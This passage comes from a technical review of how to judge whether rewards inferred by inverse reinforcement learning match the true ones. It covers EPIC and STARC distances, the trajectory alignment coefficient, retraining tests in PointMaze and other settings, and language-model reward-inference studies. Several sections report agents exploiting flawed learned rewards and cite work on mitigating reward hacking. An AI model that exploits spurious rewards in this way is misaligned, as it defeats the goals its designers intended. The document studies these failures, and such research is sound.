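For the two episodes that start in L, the totals match and the distance is 0. For all four episodes, the correlation is 0.62 and the distance is 0.43, even though the rewards are equivalent. A potential of 100 would raise the distance to 0.71, as if the rewards were unrelated. Gleave and colleagues show that shaping can also hide a real difference. If two different rewards both receive the same very large potential on one of the starting states, that potential dominates both sets of totals and the distance approaches 0.

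This happened in one of their experiments, where an agent moved along a line from a random starting point. Return correlation gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. A third method, which searches for the version of one reward closest to the other, gave 0.58 because the search was inaccurate. Comparing all the rewards took 31 hours with this method and less than two with EPIC.

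All these distances require a second reward to compare with, and outside experiments nobody has the true one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward with a person's preferences instead. The person ranks some trajectories, the reward ranks them by total, and the trajectory alignment coefficient measures the agreement:

(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

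P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In their driving example, a reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected reward of 4, so it ranks above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking matches theirs on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. That seems fairly good, even though an agent maximizing this reward would accept a one in ten chance of crashing, because the coefficient counts every disagreement equally, however much harm it could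 do.

Random starting states are a problem for this coefficient too. Muslimani and colleagues prove that it is invariant to all possible shaping only if the two trajectories in each pair share a starting state or a distribution of starting states. If a person's preferences follow the true reward, the crossing reward scores 1 on pairs of episodes with the same start, but only 0.18 on all six pairs from the table above.

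The coefficient also depends on the discount factor, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a 2026 follow-up, defines it for a reward and discount factor together. On trajectories that start in L, the earlier reward of 180 for being in R and −161.1 for heading there would score 1 at a discount factor of 0.9 and −1 at 0.89.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of rewards for a small grid game. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The rankings came from the game's score rather than from a person, so the study did not test how well the coefficient works with inconsistent human preferences. The study used 12 trajectories, and in this game, coefficients based on 12 were highly correlated with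 those based on 1,200.

Researchers also use the coefficient when they know the true reward, which then takes the place of the person. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, score learned rewards this way on 500 trajectories with the same starting state. They collect the trajectories at different stages of training a policy on the true reward, so the sample includes both good and bad behaviour. The sample may still miss behaviour that only the learned reward would encourage, much as the expert's transitions missed the mirage.

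## Do inferred rewards match the true ones in tests?

Researchers usually test an inverse reinforcement learning method on behaviour generated from a reward they chose. They can compare the inferred reward with the chosen one using EPIC or STARC distances. Most papers use simpler checks, and a reward that passes one of them can fail another.

### What the common checks measure

The table shows the results of some common checks on four rewards that a learner could return in the two-state world. The weight error is the distance between the true and inferred weights on "in R" and "action leads to R", after scaling both to length 1. The correlation is between the true and inferred rewards for the four combinations of state and action. The value lost is the true discounted reward that an agent starting in L gives up by acting optimally for the inferred reward instead of the true one.

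| Inferred reward | Weight error | Correlation | Value lost | Value lost at discount factor 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading reward | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing reward | 1.85 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative of the crossing reward | 0.77 | 0.71 | 9 | 8.09 |
| 180 for being in R, −161.1 for heading there | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0 | 8.09 |

The crossing reward ranks all policies correctly, but it has the worst weight error and the worst correlation of the four. Its negative does much better on both measures, although it ranks the policies in exactly the opposite order. A weight error close to zero would show that the learner had found the true reward, but a large one shows that it failed only if the features rule out potential shaping.

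The value lost in the original world distinguishes the crossing reward from its negative, but it does not show that the last reward will fail after a tiny change in the discount factor. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that ranks three states A, C, B instead of A, B, C. The value lost does not show this error either, until something blocks the way to A.

Testing in a changed environment catches more of these errors, but only those that matter in the environment chosen. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid, Path and Cliff, which have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid risking a fall with a penalty of 4. A researcher who tested only on grids without slipping could conclude that the rewards were equivalent.

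In large environments, nobody can compute the optimal policy exactly, so researchers use the rollout method, in which they freeze the inferred reward and train a new agent on it from scratch. This test is stricter than scoring a policy trained alongside the reward, because the new agent starts with random behaviour and gets into situations the expert never faced. A low score can still come from failed training rather than a wrong reward.

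### The PointMaze experiment

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues showed how much difference retraining can make. They learned rewards in PointMaze, a simulated task in which an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They used four methods: regression on numerical reward labels, learning from preferences between pairs of trajectories, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning with a state-only reward network, and the same algorithm with a network that also received the action. All training data came from a simulated source that knew the true reward.

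They then trained new agents on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. A policy trained for the original maze runs into the moved wall. The table gives the average true return over nine training runs, where numbers closer to zero are better. The last column gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, measured on a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

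| Reward | Policy trained with the reward | New agent, same maze | New agent, moved wall | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 | 0.00 |
| Regression on labels | – | −5.47 | −6.30 | 0.03 |
| Preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 | 0.40 |
| Adversarial, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 | 0.89 |
| Mirage | – | −30.4 | −29.1 | 0.40 |

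The policies trained jointly with the adversarial rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the same rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7 in the same maze. Potential shaping cannot explain the failure, because it would have left the optimal policy unchanged. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the transitions that the jointly trained policies made, but not for those that a new agent makes early in training.

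The state-only network failed too. Fu and colleagues' recovery theorem assumes that training converges fully, and it does not cover networks trained on only part of the maze.

The rewards learned from labels and preferences worked in both mazes. These methods had an advantage because labels and comparisons give information about bad behaviour as well as good, while an expert's demonstrations contain almost none of the bad. The experiment therefore does not show that regression is a better algorithm when only demonstrations are available.

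The scores also depend on how well training went. In the maze with the moved wall, agents trained on the preference reward scored −5.04, while those trained on the true reward scored −6.59. An imperfect reward cannot beat the true one if both agents are fully optimal, so imperfect training can produce a difference of about 1.5. The gap between the adversarial rewards and their joint policies is more than 20, which is far larger.

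New agents trained on the Mirage reward did as badly as those trained on the worst adversarial reward. Yet when measured on random exploration, the Mirage reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was only about half the regression reward's. Measuring on a mixture of random and expert behaviour revealed the flaw, because the expert often got around the wall and the random policy then strayed from the goal. Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including retraining, gives information only about the transitions it visits.

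### Later retraining tests

The failure also occurs with non-adversarial methods. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found it with rewards learned from preferences in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of preference collection, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With longer training, the original agent performed better, but new agents trained on the final reward performed worse.

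They think this happened because a skilled agent supplies mostly good trajectories, so the reward network learns little about the transition from bad to good behaviour, which a new agent has to make. The same explanation would apply to expert demonstrations.

McKinney and colleagues saw the cause more directly in a small world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely left that room, so the reward network's values for the outer room were almost arbitrary and sometimes higher than any value inside. Some new agents pursued these false rewards and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward networks lowered the false values, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original one. Averaging hardly affected the original agents, so testing only those agents would not have revealed the improvement.

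Recent results are more mixed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a flawed reward, then trains new agents on the corrected version. These agents were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when the new agent trained for much longer than the one used during the repair had. A short retraining test can therefore miss flaws in a reward.

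*Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026), a study of Arctic shipping, found the reverse of the PointMaze result. It inferred rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers, on a map of 14,206 hexagonal cells. One of the methods, PEMIRL, is adversarial and also infers a hidden "context" for each vessel. The policy trained jointly with PEMIRL's reward reached the destination on only 4.2% of test voyages, compared with 8.9% for random moves. New agents trained on the frozen reward reached it on 59.2%.

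The joint policy can therefore be a poor guide to the quality of a reward. It made unusable rewards look good in PointMaze and a usable one look bad in the shipping study. The most successful agents in the shipping study were trained on Fu and colleagues' state-only reward, which had failed in PointMaze, and 80.9% of them reached their destination. This does not prove that the reward is correct, since nobody knows the ships' true reward and reaching port is only part of what a captain wants.

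As a control, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues trained new agents on the output of a frozen discriminator from GAIL, an adversarial imitation method that does not attempt to recover a reward. These agents reached their destination on 61.7% of voyages, about as often as those trained on the PEMIRL reward. An agent can therefore learn to reach the right place from a signal that is not the reward the demonstrators followed, so this kind of success can be weak evidence that a method has recovered the true reward.

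*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods on three mazes and three robot manipulation tasks whose true rewards were known. It correlated the true and inferred rewards on the same samples of states and actions. The average correlation was 0.77 for the paper's own method, 0.66 for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and 0.47 for the weakest method.

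These averages are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues did not remove potential shaping before computing them. In the two-state world, the reward with least-squares weights of 0.447 and 0.497 reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly and ranks all policies correctly, but its correlation with the true reward is only 0.67. A correlation of 0.66 in a maze could reflect a similarly harmless difference or a serious error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations leave an offset for each state undetermined. Their method chooses offsets that keep the implied rewards small and sets the value to zero in states where a task has ended. Part of the method's higher score may come from test rewards that happen to suit its preference for small rewards.

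*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests inferred rewards in changed environments. It uses RecSim, a simulated recommendation task small enough that the best policy can be computed exactly, so imperfect training does not complicate the results. The researchers made each task's preferred genre less available, which pushed agents into states that the original behaviour rarely reached. For every additional 10 percentage points of time the agent spent in unfamiliar states, two existing methods, IQ-Learn and GenPQR, lost about 17 points of normalised return. The paper's own method, which combines data from several tasks, showed no significant decline.

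IQ-Learn was competitive before the change, so a test in the original environment would have missed its weakness. The researchers left out two environments, FourRooms and Highway, because ordinary behaviour there already covered the features that mattered. Their result therefore comes from a case where the data have a gap, and changes that stay within familiar states may do much less harm.

### Known weights in ObjectWorld

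When researchers choose the linear reward weights themselves, they can compare the inferred weights with the true ones directly. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, did this in ObjectWorld, a 10 × 10 grid with coloured objects. Sixteen features describe which colours are nearest to each cell. One simulated expert's reward function favoured red and penalised blue, and the other's did the opposite. The learner received ten 20-step trajectories from each expert and had to infer the number of experts, which trajectories came from the same expert, and each expert's weights.

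The learner sorted all 20 trajectories correctly, with an adjusted Rand index of 1.000 (a random grouping scores about 0). The average weight error, after scaling the weights to length 1, was 1.355. Two such vectors at right angles are 1.414 apart, so the recovered weights pointed in directions almost unrelated to the true ones. A maximum entropy learner that fitted a single reward to both experts had a lower error, 1.194.

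Guessing would have done about as well. The nearer of two random directions in 16 dimensions would be about 1.3 away from a given expert's weights on average. Katupilla and Lakshminath describe the important weights as accurately recovered, which is hard to reconcile with their error figure. They also found that the error stayed between 1.15 and 1.37 when they split the work among up to 16 processors. They took this stability as a sign that each processor was inferring rewards accurately, but the error would also be stable if it were always close to chance.

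Part of the problem was that the default grid contained no blue objects, so the weight on blue had no effect on behaviour and the data could not determine it. If an expert's weights on red and blue were equal in size, a learner that recovered the red weight exactly and set the blue weight to zero would still have an error of 0.77. The sampler may also have run too briefly, since it changed the weights in random steps of about 0.01 over 500 rounds, while its prior for each weight had a standard deviation of 1.

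Sorting the trajectories was easier because the learner only needed two rewards that predicted different behaviour. With a third expert, who liked black and disliked green, the learner found the right number of experts, but its grouping score fell to 0.58. Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute the drop to overlap in the experts' behaviour. They searched 20 random grids for a better one and found only one with red, blue and black objects, where the score was 0.48. They recommend checking that different rewards produce different behaviour in a test environment before using it to judge a method.

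### Language models with a known training reward

Researchers can run a similar test on language models. They train a model on a known reward, treat its answers as demonstrations, and try to infer the reward by comparing these answers with the model's answers from before training. Three studies have done this, each measuring success differently.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, on a reward for avoiding toxic language. They then fitted a linear reward to the models' internal representations so that non-toxic text would score higher than toxic text. On 500 test sentences with human labels, the inferred rewards identified toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

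This accuracy measures how well the inferred rewards agree with human toxicity labels, not with the reward used in training, so a toxicity classifier built without using either model could pass the same test. Both inferred rewards agreed with the labels slightly better than the training reward did, so they cannot have been exact copies of it.

Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output was 12.4% before this training, 6.7% after training on the true reward and 6.2% after training on the inferred one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The larger model's results are weak evidence that the rewards match, because training on the true reward hardly changed its behaviour.

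Joselowitz and colleagues saved a version of the smaller model's reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight versions classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. They regard this variety as a strength because it might reflect the range of human preferences. But the model had been trained on one particular reward, so the variety shows that classification performance is weak evidence of which reward that was.

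*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) also measured the inferred reward's distance from the training reward. The known reward was a public toxicity classifier, and the data were 20,000 pairs of answers from before and after training. The method gives extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It identifies them from either known toxicity labels or the inferred reward's own scores. The table shows the results for maximum entropy learning on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. F1 measures classification accuracy. A higher F1 and a lower distance are better.

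| Method | F1 | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failures found from labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failures found from its own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The best classifier was further from the true reward than the standard method. Patel and colleagues write that it had the lowest distance, but their results show the opposite. The version closest to the true reward used toxicity labels, which someone auditing a model for an unknown goal would not have.

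The distance is a simplified form of STARC that subtracts each reward's average score, rescales the results and adds up the absolute differences between them. It runs from 0 to 2, and two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would be about 1.4 apart, so all three rewards had captured something of the original. A model's behaviour leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. Subtracting a single average does not remove these constants, so some of the distance may be harmless.

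Patel and colleagues also used the rewards to train another model, SmolLM2-360M. Its toxicity rate fell to about 6% with a failure-aware reward, compared with 9% for a standard inferred reward and 4% for the true one. The failure-aware reward was therefore more useful than the standard one for reducing toxicity, but it may not be closer to the true reward in other respects.

The most detailed comparison is in *IR³*, by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on each of five known reward models, which covered general qualities such as helpfulness and safety rather than toxicity alone. To infer each reward, they trained a network to pick out the trained model's answer to a prompt from a set that also contained several of the original model's answers.

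They compared the scores from the inferred and true rewards. The rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The two rewards agreed on which of two answers was better 84–88% of the time, and the top tenth of answers under each reward overlapped by 89–93%. This overlap matters because further training pushes a model towards the highest-scoring answers. These are the strongest results of the three studies, but the inferred rewards still misordered roughly one pair in seven.

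Beigi and colleagues then trained new models on the inferred rewards and used GPT-4 to compare their answers with those of the originally trained models. The new models won 45.8–49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean an even match. The untrained model won only 18.2% of the time, so the inferred rewards reproduced most of the effect of training.

However, a model trained by direct preference optimization, which does not fit a separate reward network, did slightly better, with 49.6%. A model can therefore match behaviour without an accurate separate reward. Beigi and colleagues also report that the new models' answer distributions were close to the originals, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.026. But the untrained model's divergence was only 0.046, so the low figure is weaker evidence of a match than it seems.

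They accept that several rewards could explain the same model, and aim for one that explains the change in its behaviour and helps correct faults. Their results support that aim in models of this size.

### When nobody knows the true reward

One substitute for the true reward is a proxy, such as a reward fitted to a large set of human judgements. Gleave and colleagues show that if the proxy's EPIC distance from the true reward is at most ε, then

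D(inferred, true) ≤ D(inferred, proxy) + ε

A researcher can then easily compare many inferred rewards with the proxy. But they need an independent reason to believe that ε is small, since an inferred reward can be close to a bad proxy and still be wrong.

The most common check is to hold back some of the behaviour and test how well the inferred reward predicts it. This can reveal a poor model of the agent, but it cannot distinguish between rewards that lead to the same policy. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues used this check on ships that were absent from the training data, and compared the results with how often new agents reached their destination. When predictions are scored by log-likelihood, values closer to zero are better.

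| Model | Log-likelihood per decision | New agents reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Linear maximum entropy reward | −1.76 | 17.5% |
| PEMIRL reward | −1.62 | 59.2% |
| Adversarial reward without vessel context | −1.49 | 59.1% |
| Fu and colleagues' state-only reward | −1.43 | 80.9% |
| Original version of PEMIRL | −1.29 | 35.0% |
| Sequence model without a reward | −0.82 | – |

A sequence model with no reward predicted best. Among the rewards, the original version of PEMIRL predicted best, but the agents it trained were unreliable, and their success varied widely between runs. The ranking changed again for whole routes. The linear reward produced the most realistic routes, while the adversarial rewards, with and without vessel context, produced routes 12–14 times too long. A reward may do best on one of these checks only because it suits that check.

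Predicting behaviour in a new environment is a more demanding test, because a learner can't pass by copying what it has already seen. But a wrong reward can still pass if it leads to the same behaviour as the true one there, as the heading reward does when the change is a fixed penalty for being in R. Researchers can use Rolland and colleagues' rank test to check in advance whether the remaining candidates predict different behaviour in the new environment. If they don't, a correct prediction is no evidence for one candidate over another. A wrong prediction doesn't prove that the reward is wrong either, because the error may be in the behavioural model.

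Agreement between training runs can also be misleading. In the shipping study, the linear reward's weights were almost identical across random seeds (cosine similarity above 0.9999). But new agents trained on that reward reached their destination on at most 38.5% of voyages, and the rate fell to 17.5% as they learned to loiter in high-reward areas. The objective is concave, so different runs were bound to reach similar predictions whether or not the reward was right.

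Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards from different methods and data by the distance between them. They argue that a reward in a large group is more likely to be correct because several methods produced it. This is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, unlike the three that all return weights of 0.447 and 0.497 in the two-state world. Agreement is better evidence when the methods use different kinds of data, such as demonstrations and stated preferences.

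The last option is to inspect the reward itself. Gleave and colleagues cite *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, a 2020 workshop paper by Michaud, Gleave and Russell, for ways to interpret a reward network, and suggest that inspecting one reward could give some assurance about others close to it.

One simple check is to change the input and see whether the reward responds sensibly. Joselowitz and colleagues found that their better inferred rewards fell when they added toxic words to a sentence and rose when they removed them. Beigi and colleagues split each inferred reward into thousands of separate features. For a model that had learned to give overly long answers, they found 22 suspicious features, which they grouped into padding, repetition, needless caveats and general wordiness. Penalising these features made new models less wordy, which is better evidence of what the features do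 than a plausible label alone.

Inspecting a reward can still mislead an analyst about the agent's motives. The heading reward, for example, might suggest that the agent does not care about being in R. In the shipping study, each vessel's hidden context largely encoded known facts about the vessel, and including it made predictions worse. Yet changing only the context altered the PEMIRL reward 60% as much as changing the whole state and action, which looked like evidence that each ship had its own preferences.
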